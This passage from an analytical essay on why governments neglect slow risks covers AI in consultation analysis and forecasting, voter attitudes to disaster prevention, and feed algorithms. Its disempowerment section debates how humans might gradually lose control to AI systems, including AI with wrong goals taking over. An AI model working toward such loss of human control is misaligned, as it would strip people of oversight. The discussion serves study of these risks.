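Sahoo acknowledges several limits. The model treats change as smooth, although governments sometimes collapse or reform suddenly. The budget case covers only one country, and the rates of decline are uncertain. Estimating them properly would take at least 30 years of data from many institutions. The model also treats salience as something that happens to governments, although politicians and others stir up outrage on purpose. Finally, the model includes no way to rebuild capacity. Sahoo does not list this as a limit, but it affects the conclusion more than the limits that are listed.

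The model therefore shows only that if capacity can never rise and the losses continue, it will eventually drop below any threshold. It gives no reason to expect that this will happen at all, let alone after 18 years.

The hypothesis behind it is still worth testing. Pressure to react to visible crises might lead officials to delegate more decisions to AI, and delegation might erode the expertise they would need to take those decisions back. Sahoo suggests measuring, among other things, how long experts stay in prevention jobs, how well agencies coordinate without AI and how often officials challenge AI recommendations. The number of challenges would be hard to interpret by itself, because it could fall if officials gave up or if the recommendations improved. Planting errors in some recommendations and tracking whether officials caught fewer of them over the years would be more informative.

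*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models this kind of loop outside government. It models the loss of control when an AI adviser's influence depends on what happened earlier in the relationship. Evidence may be easier to look for in this setting, since researchers can follow one person's reliance on advice more easily than a state's.

### Who would still hold power

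Critics have mostly addressed the broader argument, but their objections also apply to Sahoo's version. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson points out that people could stop earning wages and still own the assets that produce income. AI systems could invest for them, so humanity's share of wealth need not fall. A few people might own most of that wealth, which Davidson considers a serious but separate danger. He guesses that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is ten times as likely as a future in which AI does what people intend and everyone still loses power.

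In the discussion below Davidson's essay, Jan Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can own things in name while having little say over them. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects money on behalf of His Majesty, but the king no longer decides how much it collects or where the money goes. Another participant added that wages provide some insurance, because workers who lose their savings can earn more. A pensioner who loses a pension may starve, and someone who lives on investments is in the same position.

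As a further reply to the essay explained, the royal example has a weakness because English kings did not lose their power slowly and peacefully. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, and James II was overthrown. These events are closer to the sudden takeovers that gradual disempowerment is supposed to differ from. The example still shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it.

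Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments would let themselves lose control. If AI advisers told them the truth, they would see the danger coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that they might see it coming and accept it in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power before AI took over. Rivals who refused such a bargain could fall behind. Another participant asked why leaders with access to good advice so often take bad advice today.

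Policy myopia may matter more here than in Sahoo's model because it could explain why leaders would ignore an accurate warning. The loss of control would be slow and hard to see, while the benefits of delegation would arrive before the next election. Policy myopia would therefore remove one of the defences that Davidson relies on, though this would not make it the main cause of disempowerment.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks competition would defeat leaders who tried to stay in charge. Owners who checked every decision would be slower than owners who let their AI systems run freely, so they would lose money and influence. This could happen even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. Davidson answers that an owner can let an AI system make money without supervision and still keep the money. They therefore disagree about whether owners who have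 stopped supervising a system could still redirect it when they wanted to, which is close to what Sahoo means by capacity.

Public resistance could also change the outcome. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People act on what they believe is happening, which can change events. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expected AI to take away their influence might organise against it well before it could. Jedlička does not predict a good outcome, and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself. The argument relies on historical comparisons, which make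 resistance plausible but don't show how strong it would be.

This objection exposes another problem with Sahoo's model, in which greater salience always leads to more delegation. If an AI system made a disastrous mistake in public, the outrage would be about delegation itself, and officials would have a strong reason to return decisions to people. A focusing event could therefore increase human control. This would be less likely if the harm came from thousands of small decisions that never made the news.

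Delegation may also be desirable, Davidson argues, because officials can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and refusing to hand decisions to AI that was better on all these counts could be a grave mistake. Kulveit asks in reply whose interests such a system would serve. If it served the state as an institution, elected leaders might end up merely approving its decisions, and if it served the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why leaders would not notice the first problem and change the system's goals.

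Finally, Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. Sahoo instead expects governments to lose their ability to respond. Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment disaster strikes from an earlier point after which nobody can prevent it. As with the suspect dam, the case for waiting depends on how likely a warning is to come in time, and nobody has a good estimate of that for a government that is slowly losing its expertise.

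## The view that AI can help governments notice slow risks

Sahoo fears that AI will leave governments with too little expertise to notice slow risks. Others argue that governments already have too little, and that AI can make up for the shortage. They say officials neglect slow risks partly because they have too few people to read and analyse the evidence. In their view, AI can now do much of this work cheaply, and its summaries and forecasts are good enough to use. They therefore expect governments that use AI to get better warnings and act on them. There is strong evidence that AI saves time, but hardly any that its warnings change what governments do.

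### The cost of reading

British officials spend about 75,000 days a year analysing responses to public consultations, in which the government invites comments on its proposals. They do this by hand, at a cost of £20 million, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. To speed up the work, a government team called the Incubator for AI built a tool named Consult. Consult proposes a list of themes, officials edit it, and language models then match each response to the themes. In 2025 it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

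The saving on a whole consultation is smaller, because officials still have to review the themes, write the report and manage the project. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that a similar tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation.

Horizon scanning, the search for early signs of new threats and opportunities, is closer to what slow risks require. Analysts at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used to review up to 800 scientific articles a month and found something useful in about 1% of them. The Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future* describes a new system that uses language models to sort more than 300,000 articles a month and has raised the analysts' hit rate to as much as 40%. A high hit rate means that analysts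 waste less time, but it doesn't measure how many important articles the system rejected. Estimating that would require someone to read a sample of the rejected articles.

### How good the summaries are

In the largest evaluation of Consult, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits and employment support. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If a reviewer finds two themes in a response and Consult finds only one of them, the score is 0.67. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of responses.

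This doesn't show that Consult is more reliable than a person, because the reviewers were correcting its draft. If two reviewers each leave 73% of the drafts unchanged and decide independently which ones to change, only about 53% of the drafts will be left unchanged by both. They will often disagree with each other even though each mostly agrees with Consult. Reviewers may also accept a theme in a draft that they would not have chosen themselves.

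The Department for Transport tested its tool with and without this advantage. The tool scored 0.93 when officials started from its draft, but 0.75 against themes that people had assigned without seeing the draft. It found 90% of the final themes when officials had seen its list, and about 75% of the themes that people had found by themselves. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the draft may not explain the whole gap. Even the lower scores are respectable for such a subjective task. Where the department could compare the two, the tool generally agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with each other.

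For slow risks, the most worrying mistakes are omissions. Reviewers of the benefits consultation added 19,047 themes to Consult's drafts and removed 6,498, so Consult missed themes about three times as often as it added wrong ones. When the Incubator for AI checked whether Consult had ranked the themes correctly, it left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. That cutoff makes sense for a summary of public opinion, but the first warning of a slow risk might come from three engineers among thousands of respondents. The transport tool looks for rare themes separately, which seems better for spotting slow risks.

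### How good the forecasts are

AI forecasting has improved quickly. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test of the same name and reported that expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 questions. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters still led the best system, from a company called Cassi AI, but if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 41% of the time (p = 0.41).

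Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from 2024, which are now two years old. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Tournaments run by Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoid the problem because people and AI systems, or "bots", answer the same questions in the same season. A team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the best bots. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

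| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The best bots are therefore about as good as the best people at this kind of question. Weaker bots are still much worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1, so a government would need to choose its system carefully.

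The tournament questions also differ from questions about slow risks. The spring tournament asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and all its questions had answers within months, whereas a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check. Small probabilities are also hard to check. The invented county with the flood-prone river needed to know whether its risk was nearer 5% or 10%. Among 99 such rivers, which is about the number of shared questions in the spring tournament, we would expect five floods if the risk were 5% and ten if it were 10%. Luck typically moves the count by two or three, so even a tournament made up entirely of such questions might not be enough to tell which forecaster was right.

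Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, identifies a more serious gap in AI's ability to predict what will happen if a government adopts a policy, which is mostly what governments want to know. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that AI had probably improved since then but was still worse than top superforecasters.

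Even a good conditional forecast may not tell officials whether a policy works. Counties with dangerous rivers are more likely to install sirens, so a forecaster could correctly predict more flood deaths in counties with sirens even if the sirens save lives. One solution is to make a separate forecast for each combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for AI. Nobody has yet shown how well this works. The institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

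The test for myopia requires estimates of both the probability of an event and the share of the damage that a measure would prevent. So far, AI has a stronger record of estimating the probability.

AI's own progress has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a famous mathematics problem from the Millennium Prize list before the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. A government that relied on these forecasts to decide when to prepare for advanced AI would probably have started too late.

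### How far governments use these tools

In 2025, 41 American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Clearer reporting rules probably explain part of the rise. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the uses, and nearly 60% of the uses with available information were pilots or had not started. Most of Brookings' examples involve office work, benefits, health care and law enforcement, so the total is weak evidence of how many agencies use AI to look for slow risks.

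Interviews with federal technologists suggest that adoption is uneven partly because some senior officials who were interested in AI could not take money away from more urgent priorities, and others had no time to learn about it. Policy myopia may therefore delay the use of AI, which has been proposed as a remedy for it. Expertise is also scarce. Since the start of 2025, the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require knowledge of AI, and Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the systems in full use for which it had this information.

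Britain's figures are less complete. A minister said in February 2026 that no single mandatory system counts the AI tools used across departments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Consult is still at an early stage. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says the team can't take on new consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

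*The AI Adoption Gap* argues that governments' slow adoption of AI is dangerous. If companies adopt AI much faster than the state does, officials may be unable to oversee those companies or respond to the problems they cause. Agencies that wait may also have to adopt AI in a hurry after a crisis, with less testing and fewer in-house experts. The essay acknowledges that hasty adoption now could weaken oversight too, so it recommends hiring technical staff and improving security while making AI easier for agencies to buy.

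This argument overlaps with Sahoo's view. An agency that rushed to automate during a crisis would probably delegate decisions that its staff could not check. Steady adoption by agencies with their own experts would reduce that danger, although neither argument draws on evidence from governments that have tried it.

### Whether better warnings change decisions

Kerr County's officials already knew that a bad flood was likely. An AI forecast might have given them a more precise estimate of the danger, but they would still have lacked the money for prevention, and prevention would still not have won anyone votes.

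Cabinets and legislatures can also deal with only a few problems at a time, so extra warnings may simply wait in a longer queue. Imagine a government that receives 20 serious warnings a year and has time to act on ten. The benefit of acting on a warning is equally likely to be any amount between nothing and $100 million. The government might choose the warnings with the largest benefits, or it might choose the most salient ones. If salience has nothing to do with benefit, the average results are:

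| Warnings a year | Decisions a year | Total benefit, choosing by benefit | Total benefit, choosing by salience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | $738 million | $500 million |
| 40 | 10 | $866 million | $500 million |
| 20 | 15 | $929 million | $750 million |
| 40 | 15 | $1,207 million | $750 million |

Doubling the number of warnings adds 17% to the total benefit if the government chooses well among them, and nothing if it picks the most visible ones. Acting on 15 warnings a year instead of 10 helps in both cases. AI would therefore do more good if it supplied warnings and also made it easier to act on them.

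AI might help governments notice slow risks. *The AI Adoption Gap* suggests tools that find compromises between interested groups, point out contradictory regulations and check whether a proposed law conflicts with existing ones. In Jones and Baumgartner's model, such tools would lower the threshold for action. The county that forgot 20% of its backlog each year never reached its threshold of 60 points, but with a threshold of 40 it would act in the tenth year. AI could also make old reports easier to find. If that halved the rate of forgetting, the county would act in the eleventh year even with the original threshold.

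Kerr County's experience partly supports this reply. AI might well have helped a small staff write the current hazard plan that the county lacked for one of its applications. But it could not have made Kerrville contribute $50,000. And if AI had helped every county in Texas submit a better application, they would all have been competing for the same $1 billion. AI seems likely to help more with preparing a decision than with getting people to agree to it or pay for it.

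The best evidence for the optimistic view would be a case in which an AI-generated warning changed a government's decision, but there does not seem to be a clear public example. The UK government says Consult helped to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. But Consult was sorting responses to a review the government had already commissioned, on a subject that already had public attention. Campaigns supplied 48,345 of the 50,114 responses (Independent Water Commission, 2025). The commission's experts themselves read the long submissions from regulators, water companies and other organisations.

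A British platform that uses AI to analyse supply chains is a more promising candidate. The Department for Business and Trade's *Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme* reports that the team behind it won an award for "informing major policy decisions", but the award does not show what ministers would have done without the platform. The defence laboratory's account of its horizon scanning does not name any decision that changed as a result. Officials may have reasons to keep such decisions secret, and many of these tools are new, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that governments ignore the warnings.

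## Whether voters oppose prevention or do not hear of it

Governments are more likely to act on a warning if doing so wins votes, but preparedness spending won none in the elections that Healy and Malhotra studied. If voters don't want prevention, telling them more about it may do little good. If they want it but never learn who provided it, better reporting could give officials a reason to act.

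### What people say they want

Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. They explained the difference between prevention and relief and warned that more spending might require higher taxes. Of the respondents, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Strong majorities chose prevention even among Republicans, Trump voters, people who distrusted the government and people who saw no need to rely on experts.

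People sometimes make up opinions to answer survey questions. To check for this, Gilens and colleagues first asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending, without mentioning prevention or relief. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief, and around nine in ten of those who raised either subject supported spending on it.

They also tested whether counterarguments would change people's minds. Half the respondents read nine reasons for putting prevention first and said whether they agreed, then read ten reasons for putting relief first and said whether they agreed with that. The other half did the same in the opposite order. The averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

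| | Support for putting prevention first | Support for putting relief first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After reading only the reasons in favour | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| After reading the reasons on both sides | 0.72 | 0.55 |

The counterarguments lowered support for both priorities by similar amounts, and support for prevention remained higher. All four averages are above the midpoint, even though nobody can consistently put each kind of spending ahead of the other. Some respondents probably agreed with whatever case they had just read. This would inflate both columns, so the gap between them is more informative than the averages themselves.

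In another part of the survey, respondents imagined a governor running for re-election who had either increased spending on prevention or left it unchanged, and then considered the same scenario for relief spending. The governor funded any increase with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

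Each respondent rated all four governors, so some may have noticed the comparison and tried to give the respectable answer. But prevention still had the advantage when Gilens and colleagues counted only the first governor each person rated. A bigger limitation is that respondents knew exactly what each governor had spent and almost nothing else. Real voters know the candidates' parties and have opinions about the economy, but may never have heard of a drainage project.

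The sample is another reason for caution, because the researchers recruited it through a survey company rather than at random from the population. They weighted the answers, but weighting can't correct for every difference between people who take online surveys and those who don't. The true figure could easily be several points away from 69%, though the sample would have to be badly unrepresentative for most Americans to prefer relief.

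The pandemic may also have inflated support for prevention in 2021. In a second survey of 2,104 adults in 2023, respondents still strongly preferred to put prevention first. But average support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points, while support for spending more on relief had fallen by 3.0. Prevention had led relief by only about 4 points on that measure in 2021, so most of the lead seems to have disappeared.

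In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 American citizens to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave preparedness $48 million. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly less than half, while Gilens and colleagues see it as evidence of broad support. The second interpretation seems better because respondents gave preparedness a much larger share than the federal government did. Bechtel and Mannino report that the government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, which leaves about $3 million of every $100 million for preparedness. But a person with no firm opinion may just split the money down the middle, so fewer people had probably thought about the question than the $48 million suggests.

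Support was weaker when the question was more concrete. Bechtel and Mannino described a $2 million dam that would reduce flood damage by about $20 million, on a river that floods once every ten years. A majority favoured building it, but more than 30% were opposed or indifferent, even though nobody had to give up any relief to pay for it.

In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022), Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor told respondents how much their state spent on preparedness and relief, how this compared with the national average and how much damage disasters had done there. According to Gilens and colleagues' summary, respondents wanted about six times as much of each, which would leave the ratio between them roughly unchanged. These surveys give good reason to doubt that most Americans oppose prevention, but are less clear about whether people would take money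 from relief to pay for it.

### What happens when people learn more

Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen third of their respondents that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These respondents allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than a group that was not told this. The increase is real but small given the size of the claimed saving, so either many people doubted the claim or their preferences depended on more than cost.

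Personal experience of a disaster made no clear difference to how people divided the money, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured it by respondents' own accounts or by records of damage and injuries in their counties. A few sentences about what preparedness saves had more effect than having lived through a disaster.

*Correcting Myopia* (Weller and Jamieson, 2023) found a similar effect in public health. In two online experiments with over 3,400 respondents, information about how well preparedness works increased support for it, even among people who had thought public health programmes were ineffective.

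These experiments measured support for policies. Trexler and Mullin (2024), in *Local News Reporting and Mass Attitudes on Infrastructure Investment*, also tested whether information would make people less likely to vote for a neglectful official. They showed 3,310 American adults an article from the fictional *Franklin Gazette* about a city voting on whether to borrow money to repair either an old dam or old sewers. The repairs would cost the average homeowner $40 a year in property tax. The mayor opposed the borrowing, and a challenger supported it.

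Some respondents read only a short bulletin about the election. Others read an article that added an investigation into years of ignored warnings, a report of a failure, or both. In the dam case, the failure had happened in a neighbouring town, so respondents were still deciding about prevention.

Among those who read the bulletin, about 60% favoured the challenger. The longer articles raised this share by 7 to 9 percentage points for the dam and 6 to 12 points for the sewers. Reporting the ignored warnings raised support about as much as reporting a failure, and reporting both raised it no more than reporting either alone. This is encouraging, because journalists might not need to wait for a focusing event to turn voters against the neglect of slow risks.

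Everyone in the experiment read the article, but not everyone reads a real newspaper. Trexler and Mullin note that surviving American newspapers have cut 56% of their newsroom jobs since 2008, and that small-market papers have cut their coverage of local politics by more than 70% on average. A reporter who covers several towns alone is unlikely to have time to read a decade of dam inspection reports.

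### What people vote for

Referendums avoid the problem of hypothetical questions, because voters know they may have to pay. Gilens and colleagues looked at statewide measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022, and found eleven that dealt only with preventing or preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of these, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. Texas voters approved $800 million to reduce flood damage, and New Jersey voters approved $400 million for dams and flood control.

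The 82% rate represents nine successes in only eleven cases, and with one fewer success it would have been 73%. The comparison shows only that prevention is about as popular as other measures legislatures put on the ballot. Legislatures may also hold these votes when they expect to win, such as soon after a flood. Still, such a high success rate would be surprising if most voters disliked paying for prevention.

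Gilens and colleagues could compare a poll with the actual vote on only one measure, a 2006 California proposition on flood prevention. In the poll, taken about two weeks before the election, 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion supported the proposition, and it passed with 64.3%. In that case at least, people did not overstate their support to the pollster.

The results are less encouraging in ordinary elections, where voters are not told exactly what they are paying for, as they are in a referendum. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) studied French municipalities where mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. It used a Heckman model to correct for the fact that mayors who run again may differ from those who don't. A natural disaster reduced a mayor's chance of re-election. Prevention plans reduced the harm to the town's budget, but voters did not reward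 mayors for having them. They did reward investment spending and lower debt.

Morvan and Paty conclude that voters are myopic, but the plans are an odd test of myopia. Paul-Venturine (2024) explains in *Build at Your Own Risks* that the plans ban new construction in the most dangerous zones and require protective measures in others. This imposes costs on landowners, whose resentment may cancel out any gratitude from other residents. French law also makes the central government responsible for drawing up the plans, so voters have a good reason not to give the mayor all the credit.

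Recent studies of climate adaptation (measures that help people cope with a changing climate) suggest that how voters respond depends on the kind of benefit. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez studied a Mexico City programme that helps households withstand water shortages, and argue in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* that such a programme can win votes. The programme is more like a relief cheque than a levee because its benefits go to particular households.

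But help for particular households does not always win votes. California temporarily banned insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfires. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* compares how support for incumbents changed in places with and without the bans, and finds no overall effect. Incumbents gained modest support where few homeowners had previously had trouble with their insurance, but none where the trouble was chronic. Residents of the worst-affected areas had a low and fairly settled opinion of the governor before the bans. Voters may therefore give a government no credit for acting on a slow problem if it waits until the problem is severe.

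Even after a bad flood, voters may reward relief rather than prevention. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, on The Journal of Politics blog, reports that the 2021 floods in Germany helped incumbents who promised money for rebuilding, while the wider political effects faded within weeks. The article concludes that such disasters mainly increase demand for practical help and compensation, not for policies that address the causes of climate change.

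The strongest sign that voters sometimes work against prevention comes from Turkey. Karagul (2025), in *Short-Sighted Demands, Long-Term Consequences*, compared neighbourhoods on either side of municipal boundaries in the region struck by the 2023 earthquake. Adjacent neighbourhoods should have had similar shaking, so differences in destruction may reflect how well each municipality had enforced its rules. Neighbourhoods that the same party had governed for more than 25 years suffered about 20% less destruction than adjacent ones where parties competed for power.

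Karagul argues that electoral competition weakens politicians' incentive to uphold safety rules. If that is right, voters' ignorance can't fully explain underinvestment in prevention, since politicians in close races would gain from relaxing rules only if somebody wanted them relaxed. Strict building rules cost owners money every time they build, whereas most survey questions ask about public spending, whose cost everyone shares. But municipalities where one party won elections for 25 years were not chosen at random. They might also have had newer buildings or better-qualified staff, and a comparison at the boundary can't fully rule that out.

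### What politicians believe about voters

Even if voters want prevention, officials may not know it. Anderson and colleagues surveyed both the public and state legislators. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief based on the study, reports that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators typically thought people cared more about relief.

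Correcting this mistake might not be enough, because the legislators also said they would respond less to attentive voters' preferences about preparedness than to those about relief. They might still favour relief after seeing a poll that showed equal support for both. But they were open to spending more on preparedness, so many may have lacked a political reason to act rather than objected to the policy.

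In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) asked more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada to imagine a failing bridge. They could choose emergency repairs that would last ten years, or a new bridge that would take five years to build, disrupt traffic throughout and last at least sixty years. A majority chose the new bridge in each of the three annual surveys. When the researchers rewrote the question to emphasise the traffic and the residents' frustration, support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points.

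About 48% of the politicians thought voters focus on the short term, 35% thought they focus on the long term, and the rest were in the middle. Those who believed voters were short-sighted were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge. The extra disruption also seemed to put them off more, although the study's evidence for that difference isn't firm.

This doesn't prove that beliefs about voters cause short-sighted decisions. Politicians who care about the distant future may assume that voters do too, and those who prefer a quick fix may blame voters for that choice. Researchers could test whether these beliefs affect decisions by giving a random half of the politicians accurate polling and seeing whether their choices changed.

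Sheffer and colleagues found no sign that politicians became more short-sighted as an election approached. This counts against the simplest version of the electoral account, but there are several possible explanations. Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so they may have little to fear. They might also change their behaviour only in the last few weeks of a campaign, which would be hard to detect in a yearly survey. And a visibly crumbling bridge is a poor stand-in for a hidden risk, so politicians may be more far-sighted about it than about sirens or emergency training.

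News coverage may influence officials directly. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mullin and Hansen told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a large tax increase.

Some officials may prefer that nobody hears about prevention. Magontier (2020) bases a model on the idea that a project to reduce a danger also reveals that the place is dangerous. A flood wall protects a town's houses but may frighten off buyers. Homeowners could want the wall and still object to a mayor publicising it.

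### Reconciling the surveys with the elections

The simplest explanation that reconciles these findings is that voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. The lack of publicity could also sustain itself. An official who thinks nobody cares about flood defences will not publicise them. Voters then don't hear about them, and the official gains no votes and becomes more convinced that nobody cares.

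However, a rough calculation suggests that voters would have to be extremely ignorant of prevention spending for ignorance alone to explain why they reward it less than relief. Suppose voters who hear about spending respond as they did to the hypothetical governors, so that prevention wins 3.3 times as much support as relief. In Healy and Malhotra's data, even the upper end of the plausible range for preparedness spending's effect on votes was about a sixth of the estimated effect of relief. Voters would then have to be about twenty times as likely to hear about relief as about prevention. If 60% of them heard about relief, only about 3% could have heard about prevention. This is conceivable for staff training but hard to believe for a large levee.

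The calculation probably goes wrong by treating all relief alike. In real elections, only direct payments to individuals won votes, and the hypothetical governor made no such payments. A person can sincerely prefer prevention in a survey and still vote for the party that paid for their lost crops. The most likely explanation is therefore that most people favour prevention, but few know who provided it, and it seldom matters enough to decide their vote.

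If so, officials have less to fear from spending on prevention than they think, though voters may not reward them for it. Nicholas Short, a researcher who worked with Gilens, similarly says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. A county that can't agree on who should contribute $50,000 would find those conditions hard to meet.

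A field experiment in real elections could largely settle whether voters oppose prevention or do not hear of it. Researchers would find towns whose leaders had recently paid for both prevention and collective relief, such as clearing debris. Shortly before an election, they would send households in some randomly chosen precincts a factual leaflet on the prevention, who had voted for it and what it cost. Households in other precincts would receive a similar leaflet about the relief, or no leaflet. The researchers would then compare official vote counts across the groups and survey some residents to see who remembered the leaflets.

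An experiment of moderate size would be enough. Suppose the prevention leaflet moved its readers by 8 points, about as much as the articles in Trexler and Mullin's experiment. If a quarter of voters read it, the incumbent's share would rise by about 2 points. If changes in that share normally varied between precincts with a standard deviation of 5 points, researchers would need roughly 100 precincts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

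If voters who learned about prevention rewarded officials for it, a lack of information would largely explain why it won so few votes in earlier elections. If they remembered a leaflet about prevention but voted as before, they would approve of prevention without basing their vote on it, and better publicity would not give officials much reason to provide it.

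## Whether AI systems put the urgent ahead of the important

Voters can't reward prevention they never hear about, and AI systems now influence what they hear. Recommender systems rank social media posts, campaigners use AI to write to officials, and language models summarise documents and give advice. Sahoo's theory of salience capture implies that such systems will favour whatever draws attention. One way to check is to trace information from an event to a decision and see where a slow risk loses attention.

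Suppose an engineer warns that a levee is sinking by an inch a year. The warning might appear in residents' feeds, prompt them to write to the council, go into a summary of the council's mail and affect the advice an AI system gives. Small biases at each step would compound. If the levee warning got through each of these four steps 80% as often as an equally serious warning about a burst water main, and neither could reach the council another way, the levee warning would affect the decision only 41% as often.

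### What the public sees

Engagement ranking orders what people see by how likely they are to click, reply or share. To find out what it promotes, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order.

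The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, its average tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Its selections were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Users liked the algorithm's selections slightly better overall but liked its political selections less, so the tweets that hold people's attention are not always the ones they want to see.

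This doesn't show whether the algorithm favours urgent problems over slow ones, because an angry tweet could be about this morning's flood or about ten years of ignored dam inspections. A chronological feed is also a poor baseline, because it puts the newest posts first whatever their importance. An engagement algorithm could do better by bringing back an important warning from last week.

Later experiments tested whether changing people's feeds changes their attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, studied 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) before the 2024 American election. For a week, a browser extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or support for undemocratic practices down some users' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds. On a 100-degree scale, seeing fewer such posts made users 2.11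 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, while seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. Anger also fell or rose by about 5 points out of 100 while people used the feed, but a survey after the experiment found no clear effect on emotions.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, came closer to measuring what people want governments to work on. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, then asked them to rank policy areas by priority. Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised the priority they gave to issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had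 found through it.

A feed can change which problems people put first, but Gauthier and colleagues sorted the problems by party, not by how visible they are or how soon they do harm. Crime is visible, but so are many of the problems that Democrats emphasise.

The data on what users saw may matter more for slow risks. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one, which showed more posts from political activists and entertainers. Bringing slow risks to public attention requires someone to read documents such as dam inspection reports, and reporters do that more often than entertainers. Activists might do it too, though, and some slow risks owe most of their publicity to them.

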